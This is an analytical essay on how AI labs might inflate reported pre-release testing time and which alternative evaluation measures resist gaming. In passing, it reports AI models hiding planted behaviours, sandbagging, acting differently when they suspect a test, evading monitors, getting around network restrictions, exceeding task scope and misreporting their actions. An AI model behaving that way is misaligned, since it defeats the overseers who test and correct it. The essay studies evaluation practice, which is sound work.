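| Four hours in emergency departments | ambulances waiting outside, placeholder admissions | probably software that timed each patient | shorter visits and, by one estimate, fewer deaths |
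| Eight minutes for ambulances | altered times, a convenient start, selective categories | little, until inspectors studied the times | probably some, but the amount is unknown |
| Nursing hours reported by homes | extra staff before an inspection | very little | no evidence |
| Nursing hours from payroll | frequent changes of staff, which the hours don't show | records of every day, tied to wages | a more accurate figure; the effect on care is unknown |

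Falsification seems to have been rarest where a system recorded times as part of the daily work. Emergency departments in 2011 had software that tracked each patient and alerted doctors as the time limit approached. Staff could still admit someone unnecessarily to meet the limit, but changing the recorded time afterwards was probably harder. Payroll records have a similar advantage because homes keep them to pay staff rather than to satisfy a regulator. Access logs might also make AI testing time harder to falsify, although they would show only that someone used the model.

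With either kind of record, people could still do something pointless and record it accurately. The placeholder admissions really happened, so finding them took a second source of information, in this case the records of what care patients received afterwards. Patient surveys were another such source for the four-hour target. For AI testing, the closest equivalent would be an account from the evaluators.

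Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of the data and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will check. They also favour visits in person, citing research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always get a useful tip from staff during a visit. The 2025 report about OpenAI's shorter testing times also came from insiders.

Real improvement was most likely when an organisation could get better at the task quickly and had a strong reason to. Emergency departments could see patients sooner by hiring staff and reorganising their work, and the fines and the threat to managers' jobs gave them a reason to do so. But the same pressure encouraged pointless admissions, so a regulator can't expect a larger penalty to produce only real improvement.

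### Where the comparison with AI labs is weak

England's emergency departments recorded millions of visits, enough for researchers to see a peak within a single ten-minute interval and estimate what caused it. AI labs release only a few major models a year. If four of a lab's last five testing windows lasted exactly 20 business days, an outsider couldn't tell from this alone whether the lab had padded them or had honestly planned its testing around a 20-day rule. Tests that look for unusual patterns in final digits would be useless with so few cases.

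Outcomes are also harder to track for AI models than for hospital patients. Gruber and colleagues could link hospital visits to official death records, but a dangerous ability that evaluators missed may cause no visible harm for years, or a safeguard added after release may prevent the harm. A study of whether longer testing windows lead to safer models would have few releases to compare and very few known failures.

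AI labs can refuse to be measured, and this difference from hospitals and nursing homes could matter most. English hospitals couldn't turn away the government's auditors or opt out of the star ratings, and American nursing homes have to submit their payroll data. External access to AI models before release is still largely voluntary. If a new measure makes a lab look bad, the lab can give evaluators less access or stop answering questions. xAI returned no survey for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, after reporting more than five weeks of access in the previous one. Its reasons are unknown.

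English auditors could check only a sample of trusts, and most gaming was discovered by chance. With only a few AI labs and a few major releases a year, someone could examine the dates and records for every release, if the labs agreed or the law required it.

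## Has any AI lab done this, and how could an outsider tell?

No published account appears to show an AI lab lengthening a testing window to look careful. As of late 2026, no evaluator, former employee or journalist seems to have publicly accused a lab of this, though a less prominent claim could have gone unnoticed.

The complaints on record are about too little testing time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. According to a New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees warned by email that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives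 replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on time.

A lab under pressure to launch could still pad its figures by opening access early and rushing the real testing. But the published figures don't look padded. Of the ten releases since September 2024 in miclchen's timeline, only GPT-5 has an access period longer than three weeks. Anthropic said outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice", which a company trying to make its testing look better would probably have left out.

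### Why the lack of a case is weak evidence

Outsiders rarely see the terms of a testing arrangement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), contracts are negotiated individually and mostly stay private, and developers have a good deal of influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Such a review can be harmless. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI quotes a METR statement that an earlier review led to no changes in conclusions or tone. Still, an evaluator that noticed padding would probably need the lab's permission to write about it.

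An evaluator might also prefer to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR depends on good working relationships with the companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A complaint about an idle first week could easily fall into that category, because it would be hard to prove that the lab had caused the delay on purpose, and the delay would be weak evidence about whether the model was dangerous.

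Outsiders have few figures to check. Miclchen found access periods or approximate dates for 13 releases between March 2023 and April 2026, and one of those periods, for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, is just "a number of weeks". Labs have also had little to gain from a longer window so far, so even if none has padded it, that wouldn't show how they would behave if more depended on its length.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that labs haven't padded their testing windows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs had deliberately padded three windows and that each case had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. The chance that none of them would have come to light is 0.9³, or 73%. Unless leaks are much more likely than that, we would expect to hear of no cases whether or not labs had padded.

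### What labs did when a public score was at stake

The evidence about AI leaderboards is better. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and companies and journalists follow the ranking closely.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Meta had entered a different version of one of these models, Maverick, on the Arena. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged this in the fine print of its launch materials, where it called the Arena entry an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation.

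Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". In the statement, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena also said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, tightened its policies and added the public version of Maverick to the Arena. The Decoder reported that the public version did much worse. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants".

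Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta hadn't made it clear that the score didn't apply to the model people could download.

According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was starting his own company and was openly critical of Meta, so he may not be a neutral witness, but his account fits what Meta had already disclosed about the Arena.

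Meta had also tested many versions privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 Arena match-ups between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their developers. They counted 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten and academic labs had none. LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims but not the count of 27.

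A company that tests several variants can publish the best score and withhold the others. This raises its published score even if the variants are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them.

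LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores lie within each other's margins of error. That is correct, since each margin was about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that may choose between two equally valid scores will choose the one that happened to come out higher.

The two sides mainly disagree about how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide because the paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena notes that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects that gain to disappear as new votes come in. With margins of error as wide as those in the Cohere experiment, the best of 27 identical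 copies would start out a little over 20 points too high on average. That would have been enough to pass several competitors, but probably not to make a weak model look like a leading one.

LMArena also denies that it favoured large companies. It says that a policy it published in March 2024 let any developer test as many variants as the system had room for. It promised to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

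### From leaderboards to safety tests

The Maverick case shows that a lab can present a different version from the one it releases, describe it accurately in small print and still mislead most readers. A lab could do the same, without stating anything false, by reporting a long testing window that began with an early checkpoint. It might not break any rule, because few rules specify which version must be tested.

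A lab benefits when its model looks strong on the Arena, but it may prefer the model to look weak in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a high score can mean more safeguards, a delay or bad publicity. A lab that wanted to game such a test would hand over a less capable version and publish the lowest of several scores. It wouldn't always want a low score, since it could, for example, sell a model that is good at finding software flaws to security companies. It would also risk embarrassment if customers soon found abilities that the evaluators had missed.

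A company that enters 27 private variants of a model on a leaderboard gets 27 chances of a lucky score. In safety testing, however, an evaluator who sees many checkpoints of a model can learn how its abilities developed, so a large number of versions is not by itself a sign of gaming. Whether the lab publishes all the results matters more.

Outsiders could also check Maverick much more easily than a safety test. LMArena had thousands of votes on the customised version, and anyone could download the public one. After a safety test, the public may get the released model but almost never the checkpoint that evaluators used. If a lab had given an evaluator an unusually weak checkpoint for three weeks, outsiders would have no copy of it to compare with the released model.

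Meta's conduct makes it more believable that a lab would exploit a loosely defined public measure, but none of this is evidence about testing time. Padding a testing window would be a different act, and labs have so far had less to gain from it.

### Patterns that could point to padding

If testing windows mattered more, an outsider could check the published dates for signs that labs were inflating them. Many windows might last exactly 20 business days, the figure in the EU Code, much as patient departures from English emergency departments peaked just before the four-hour target. This could also happen innocently if labs and evaluators had adopted the Code's figure as a standard contract length and used all of it.

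A single match is very weak evidence that a lab inflated its testing time. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 in July 2025, the month the EU released the Code, and exactly 20 business days before the launch. But the published length of METR's evaluation is three weeks, and a lab that had arranged the dates to reach 20 business days would presumably have reported that instead.

An outsider would need daily records to tell whether a lab stretched a testing window to 20 days or planned it at that length. The records would have to show how much each evaluator used the model and how many people it assigned to the testing. If labs were stretching shorter windows, evaluators would do less work per day in windows of exactly 20 days than in those of 17 or 23.

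Windows could also get longer while the list of tests stays the same. Suppose a lab's system cards report two weeks of outside testing for one model and four for the next, with the same six evaluations each time. The evaluator may have been idle for half of the second window, or it may have run each task twenty times instead of five, or replaced short tasks with long ones under the same name. Some work is also never published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including government bodies, prefer not to publish their full findings. The number of runs, the computing power used and the hours of staff time would help show whether the evaluator did more testing. If all three doubled along with the window, it did, even though the system cards list the same evaluations.

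A change in the access dates would be a more specific sign. In a hypothetical case, evaluators of one model get a first checkpoint ten days before launch and the release candidate four days before. For the next model, they get the first checkpoint 25 days before launch but the release candidate still only four days before. The reported window grows by 15 days without giving evaluators any more time with the release candidate.

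Evaluators may have asked for this, since Apollo Research, for one, wants testing to start well before the final version exists. To judge the 15 extra days, an outsider would need to know whether the evaluator ran tests and sent the lab any findings during that time, and whether the lab changed the model in response. At present, outsiders would struggle even to notice the pattern. For METR's work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, miclchen's timeline gives dates for the first checkpoint and the preliminary findings, but not for the arrival of the final version.

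Finally, an evaluator's account could differ from the lab's. If a lab reports four weeks for testing and an evaluator says it had one, the difference should be investigated. They may be counting differently, as OpenAI and METR probably were with o3, or the lab may be quoting the longest access any evaluator had, while the complaint comes from a different evaluator. To settle it, both sides would have to give start and end dates, the version tested and the unit of counting for each evaluator.

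Agreement between the lab's account and the evaluator's is weaker evidence than it seems. Under an arrangement like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lab approves the evaluator's text before publication. Charnock and colleagues also report that much of the information evaluators receive about a model is unverifiable. An evaluator that cannot verify which checkpoint it tested can unknowingly repeat the lab's mistake.

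### Why a cluster would be hard to detect

There are too few releases for a statistical test for clustering to work well, though it sounds more objective than comparing stories. Suppose labs publish a dozen testing windows a year, and a fifth of them would last exactly 20 business days even if nobody cared about the number, because people like to plan in whole weeks. There would then be an average of 2.4 such windows a year even if no lab were gaming the measure.

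Some honest years will have more by luck. Five or more of the twelve windows would last exactly 20 days in about 7% of honest years, and six or more in about 2%. An analyst who wants to raise a false alarm in less than 5% of honest years therefore needs to see at least six. The table shows how often six or more would occur if labs padded some of the remaining windows to 20 days.

| Share of the other windows padded to 20 days | Average number at 20 days, out of 12 | Chance of six or more |
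|---|---|---|
| none | 2.4 | 2% |
| one in eight | 3.6 | 12% |
| one in four | 4.8 | 33% |
| one in two | 7.2 | 84% |

If labs padded a quarter of the windows they could have padded, the analyst would miss the padding in two years out of three. Combining three years of releases would raise the chance of detection to about 84%. But the rules, the tests and the labs' normal schedules might all change over three years, and the analyst would then no longer know what share of unpadded windows to expect at 20 days.

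Even a dozen releases a year is optimistic. Miclchen's 13 releases over three years come to about four a year, and with four windows the chance of detecting the same amount of padding falls to 18%. The calculation also assumes that each release's window was decided separately. If one lab signs a standard four-week contract and uses it for three models, those three windows are one piece of evidence.

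A positive result wouldn't show whether labs had inflated their testing time, because labs that adopted the EU's 20-day figure and tested on every one of those days would produce the same cluster. Data from more releases wouldn't resolve this. The analyst would have to find out what evaluators did during the 20 days.

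## Which other measures are harder to inflate?

Several other measures would show what evaluators did, and whether it made a difference, more directly than a count of days does. A lab could game all of them, but gaming some would require delaying a launch or getting outsiders to cooperate, whereas a lab gives up almost nothing by adding an idle day to the count.

### Days on the release candidate

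This measure counts the working days on which an evaluator could test the release candidate. The count starts with the evaluator's first query, stops when access ends or the lab launches the model, and excludes days when the connection was down. In the earlier example of a 28-day window, the count was four days.

Sharing an early checkpoint doesn't increase the time between a model's completion and its launch. To increase it, a lab has to finish the model sooner or launch it later, and both are hard for a company racing its competitors.

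However, the lab decides what to call a release candidate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to "production release candidates", in the plural, which is normal because a lab may reject its first candidate. But a lab that wanted a higher figure could start counting at the first candidate and keep changing the model. A strict rule would restart the count after every change.

The strict rule discourages labs from repairing flaws found late in testing. Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw in a safeguard on day 18 of a required 20. The lab could repair it in an afternoon, but the repair would add another 20 days, so the lab has a reason to call the flaw minor and leave it alone. A better rule would restart the count only for the tests that the change could affect. The lab could then repair the flaw and keep the days already counted for other tests. It might report 20 days for biology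 and three for jailbreaks.

Even a careful count of testing time covers only the version released at launch, and a model can change after that while keeping its name. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at their launch. An evaluator can also be idle with a release candidate as easily as with an earlier checkpoint, so readers also need some measure of the work the evaluator did.

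### Hours, runs and computing

Evaluator hours are the hours an evaluator's staff spend designing, running and interpreting tests. A completed run is one attempt by the model at one task that ends with a usable score, so crashed attempts don't count. Computing use is the amount of processing the tests needed, measured, for instance, in tokens. An evaluator can add up all three from its timesheets and test software.

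Automated testing makes these figures necessary because it has made days a poorer measure of how much testing was done. Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, wants ten attempts at each, and needs half an hour per attempt. If it does the 1,000 runs one after another, they take 500 hours, or three weeks without a break. If it does 50 at a time, they take ten hours and can finish overnight.

Reading the results takes longer than running the tests. If a person needs ten minutes to check what the model did in a run, checking 1,000 runs takes 167 hours, or seven working days for a team of three. A lab could complete a thousand runs in a two-day window and still not have time to notice that the model had cheated in fifty of them. Software can do some of the reading, and in the largest tests it has to. OpenAI compared the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra and an older model in a simulation with more than 54,000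 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding tool. At ten minutes per task, one person would need 9,000 hours to read the results for a single model.

More runs are especially useful when a model keeps failing. If it fails a task in all ten runs, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 26%. If it fails in all 100 runs, the evaluator can rule out rates above 3%.

A lab can easily inflate the number of runs by making each one shorter. Google DeepMind's machine-learning tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro included 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each set adds up to about 32 hours. There can be good reasons for either length, but a reader who saw only the number of runs would think the first set contained nearly three times as much testing.

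Better testing can also involve fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can estimate its performance more directly than by collecting answers. Giving evaluators this access might therefore reduce the number of runs. Computing use has a similar problem, because a lab could raise it by letting the model produce a lot of useless text.

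Staff hours are harder to inflate, because someone has to pay for them, but they are a poor guide to what testers find. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) summarises studies of software inspection, in which people read code or documents to look for faults. Inspectors found between 0.16 and 6 defects per staff-hour. Inspections caught 30% of defects in the median case, with a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. Testing an AI model is different work, but there is no obvious reason to expect its results per hour to vary less. A lab could also accumulate many cheap hours by hiring inexperienced testers.

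Publishing staff hours alongside the number of test runs makes inflation easier to spot. If an evaluator reports ten thousand runs and twelve staff hours, a reader can at least question how many of the results anyone reviewed.

### The completed share of a test plan

Before access begins, an evaluator can list the tests it plans to run, including the number of attempts and the tools it will use. After testing, it reports the share it completed, such as 75% if it finished 30 of 40 planned tests.

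This shows what the evaluator had to leave out, which a number of days can't show. The practice also fits the guidance in *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run their tests.

A count of completed tests can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator plans 35 short tests and five long simulated cyberattacks, and the simulations would take 60% of the planned hours. If the evaluator runs out of time, it will probably drop the simulations. It will then have completed 87.5% of the tests but only 40% of the planned work, and it will know little about attacks that need many steps. Weighting each test by its planned hours would help, and so would listing the dropped tests.

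A lab can easily complete 100% of a testing plan if the plan contains few tests. Labs have considerable influence over the scope of outside assessments, so a lab could agree to a short list of tests that any competent team would finish in a week. Tests that software can run and grade are also the easiest to finish. The International Network warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score, which may not be what the evaluator most wants to know. Comparing the plan with the one for the lab's previous model would reveal some of this.

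Sticking to a plan can also be a mistake. If the model does something alarming on the second day, the evaluator should probably drop some routine tests to investigate. The International Network advises evaluators who adjust a test while running it to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. With that record, an evaluator could report that it completed 70% of its original plan and replaced the rest with more urgent work.

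### The evaluator's own statement

Evaluators usually know best whether they had enough time. For each release, they could answer the same few questions: whether they had enough time to support their conclusions, what they left undone, and whether the missing work could change the result. The answers would not produce a number, but readers could follow them from one release to the next.

METR volunteered this kind of information about OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It said it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. This caveat is more useful than the 15 days that OpenAI reported, because readers can infer from it that the scores are probably too low.

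METR also acknowledged that its setup for o3 was not robust to sandbagging. More days with the same setup wouldn't have solved that problem. For an earlier model, o1-preview, METR found no more ability than in the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. Without that caveat, the result would have sounded much more reassuring.

Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", according to the system-card passage that miclchen quotes.

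The LessWrong commentary *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* instead attributes the missing assessment to the model being too good at recognising tests. Both explanations could be right, because if the model recognised Apollo's existing tests, Apollo would have needed time to build new ones.

Testing time may not be enough, however. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When researchers removed the parts of the model's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with ordinary access can't edit a model's reasoning, so another month of ordinary testing would have measured the 13.2% more precisely without revealing the 24.2%. Apollo does this kind of testing and wants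 to do more of it, so it isn't neutral, but the experiment supports its case for deeper access. A standard statement should therefore cover the kind of access as well as the time.

A lab could game these statements by insisting on approving the text, choosing evaluators who rarely complain, or no longer inviting an evaluator whose last statement was unfavorable. Evaluators may also give the same answer every time, calling their time sufficient because they depend on the lab's goodwill or too short because they want longer contracts. To make such routine answers harder, the form could require evaluators to say what they would do with two more weeks and which of their conclusions might change.

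### The share of planted faults found

Another measure is the share of planted problems that evaluators find. An organiser builds a known problem into a copy of a model and gives the copy to evaluators who don't know what the problem is. If the organiser does this with eight problems and the evaluators find six, the share is 75%. This directly measures the evaluators' ability to find problems, while the number of testing days is only indirect evidence of it.

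In 2025, Anthropic researchers and others ran an auditing game of this kind. They trained a model to "reward hack", which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who didn't know the objective used auditing tools to look for it, and three found it. This is encouraging, but with so few teams, one more failure would have reduced the success rate to half. The researchers also couldn't repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer.

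The kind of access mattered in another 2025 game, in which the models deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers) was not enough to identify those models.

AuditBench is a successor that researchers can repeat as often as they like, because it uses an AI agent in place of the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues started with 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

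The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to produce many varied openings for the tested model to complete.

The agent's success depended heavily on how researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, and the agent had the same budget for both. A count of hours or tokens would have been almost the same for the two groups.

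More tools didn't always help, either. On the hardest group, the agent succeeded less often with nine of the twelve additional tools than with ordinary chat. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those. An evaluator with extensive access can therefore find less than one limited to ordinary chat.

A lab that planted its own faults could raise its score by choosing easy ones. On the figures above, this could more than double the agent's success rate without improving the agent. The lab could also hint to the testers what kind of fault to expect, or run several exercises and publish only the best result. These methods all fail if an outsider plants the faults and reports every exercise.

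The organiser also has to check that each fault is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria registered in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. A team that found exactly those seven behaviours would have scored 54% if all 13 were counted, or 100% if only the seven that were clearly present were counted.

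Generous marking can inflate the score too. A study of software design reviews, *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), planted defects in 47 documents. The judges who decided which defects a review had reported also received six invented defects for each document, without knowing which were which. If judges credit a review with an invented defect, they are being too lenient. Suppose they credit testers with 60% of the planted faults and 10% of the invented ones. The corrected share is

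(0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.56

or 56%. The correction assumes that judges are equally lenient about both kinds.

Even a score that has not been inflated applies only to faults like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than problems that develop during ordinary training. Faults that a capable model hides could be even harder to find. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform in evaluations without being detected. Finding a high share of planted faults is therefore good evidence that testers are competent, but weaker evidence that the released model is safe.

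### Escapes, and an estimate of what remains

An escape is a serious problem found after release that testing before release should have caught. The simplest measure is the number of escapes within a fixed period, such as six months. Another is the percentage of serious problems that escaped. If testers found 16 before release and users found four more afterwards, 20% escaped.

The escape rate measures a result of testing rather than the time spent on it. A lab could not improve its escape rate by adding idle days to its testing window, because it would catch no problems on those days.

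The definition excludes some important failures. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it wasn't an escape under this definition because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, not after a release.

A lab could keep its number of escapes, the problems its testing missed, low by calling problems minor, blaming users for misuse, or arguing that no reasonable test would have caught them. It could lower the percentage of problems that escaped by counting trivial ones among those it found in time. The number of known escapes also depends on how many people use a model, so a model with a thousand users will probably have fewer than an equally flawed one with a hundred million.

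Counting escapes can also discourage a lab from looking for them. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found three more invalid solutions in a web-browsing test. It lowered the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73% and published the correction. This was a small error in a test rather than a dangerous fault in the model, but it illustrates the problem, because a lab that never rechecked its results would have had nothing to correct.

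The other drawback is the delay, since customers need to know about a problem before they use the model. Before release, two teams can estimate how many problems remain by comparing the problems each one found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

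Suppose Team A finds 12 problems and Team B finds 10, and six of these are the same. Team B has found six of Team A's 12 problems, or half. If it finds half of all problems, its 10 must be half of the total, so there are 20. As a formula:

total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about four remain.

Small numbers make the estimate uncertain. If the teams had found five problems in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 24, with seven still to be found. If they had found seven in common, it would be about 17, with two still to be found. More teams would help. In software inspection, the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014). An AI release may have four outside evaluators, but they seldom all test for the same thing.

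The calculation also assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to miss the same problems, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the model has ten more problems that appear only in languages neither team speaks. The true total is now 30, and 14 problems are still unfound. But the teams' lists haven't changed, so the estimate is still 20, with four unfound.

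A partial blind spot has the same effect. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of ten easy problems and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 difficult ones. On average, each team finds ten problems, 6.6 of which the other team also finds. The estimated total is about 15, and the teams have found more than 13 between them, so testing looks nearly complete. But about 17 of the 30 problems remain unfound, nearly all of them difficult.

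Statisticians have developed versions of the method that allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies one to software tested by a large crowd of people. In its worked example, six samples of test reports contain 12 different bugs. Because seven of them appear in only one sample, the method predicts a total of 24. But it can't account for a problem that no tester could have found.

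A lab that wanted a low estimate could hire two evaluators who use the same public list of jailbreaks. If Team A found 12 problems, Team B found 10, and nine were the same, the estimated total would be about 13, all of which the teams had already found. Evaluators who specialise in different areas would push the estimate too high. SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.5's biological capabilities would hardly overlap with Irregular's on its cyber capabilities, so the formula would give an enormous total, or none at all if nothing overlapped. Capture-recapture is only useful if a lab pays two teams to look for the same kinds of problems in different ways.

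The lab wouldn't have to publish the problems it found. With two inspectors, the method in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) needs the number of defects that only the first found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. Someone would still have to read both lists and decide which findings were the same problem. A lab that did this itself could lower the estimate by treating different problems as the same one.

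### Whether the results changed anything

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. A lab could report how many days passed between an evaluator's findings and the release, how many serious problems it fixed, how many fixes the evaluator retested, and whether the lab delayed or stopped the release.

The number of days before release is easy to calculate if the evaluator dates its report. METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 came six days before release, which may be enough time to adjust a filter but is hardly enough to retrain a model. A longer gap gives the lab more time to act, though the lab may just wait. A similar measure for problems inside the lab can be counted in hours. When an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September 2026, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours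 later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The number of problems a lab says it has fixed is less informative than the number of fixes an outside evaluator has retested. Suppose an evaluator reports eight serious problems. The lab says it has fixed six, and the evaluator has time to retest three. The lab can report that it fixed 75% of the problems, but the evaluator has checked fixes for only 38%.

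AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5's updated safeguards is an example of a missing retest. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public was left with "OpenAI's word". But the public did learn that AISI's testing had led to changes, which a figure for testing time wouldn't have shown.

A retest should use new attacks as well as the original one, because a lab can train a model to refuse a particular prompt without removing the weakness behind it. When testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also ran a separate set of attacks generated by AI models, half of which came from a model it had not used to produce training data. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but an outside evaluator could use the same design.

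A lab gives up the most when it responds by stopping a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

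Mint adds that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. It had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task got difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

The decision is good evidence that test results mattered, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a more capable product. The tests were internal, so it isn't evidence about outside testing. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after several security incidents, and nobody outside the company can tell how much that influenced the decision.

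Later events make the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra harder to interpret. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model from the same generation. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this model is more likely to stay within scope than GPT-5.6 Terra, but that comparison is with an older Terra, not the shelved Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

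For customers, the cancelled release meant a delay of some weeks. The delay may have been very useful if OpenAI used it to correct the behaviour. To find out, a reader would need the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of scope and honesty. In principle, a lab could win praise for stopping a release, then launch nearly the same model under the next number. It could also announce the cancellation of a model that it had never seriously planned to sell. Nothing indicates that OpenAI did either.

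Smaller changes are easier to stage. A lab could leave a few obvious faults in the release candidate, let the evaluator find them, and report that it fixed them all. A lab that changes nothing may have ignored its evaluators, or it may have solved its problems months earlier during training. Rewarding the number of fixes would favour labs that bring unfinished models to the evaluator. Knowing how many deliberately planted faults the testing caught, and how many real faults it missed that surfaced later, can help a reader tell a well-prepared model from a poorly tested one.

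### How the measures compare

Nobody has measured how hard it would be for a lab to fake these figures. The table ranks them from hardest to easiest to fake, judging by the weaknesses of each, with nominal duration at the bottom for comparison.

| Measure | Cost of faking | When it informs | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases stopped | high, if the lab had really planned the launch | before release | the lab |
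| Planted faults found | high if an outsider plants them, low if the lab does | before release, or between releases | whoever planted them |
| Days on the release candidate | fairly high, because real days delay the launch | at release | the lab; the evaluator knows when it received each version |
| Fixes retested by the evaluator | fairly high | shortly before release, if there is time | the evaluator and the lab |
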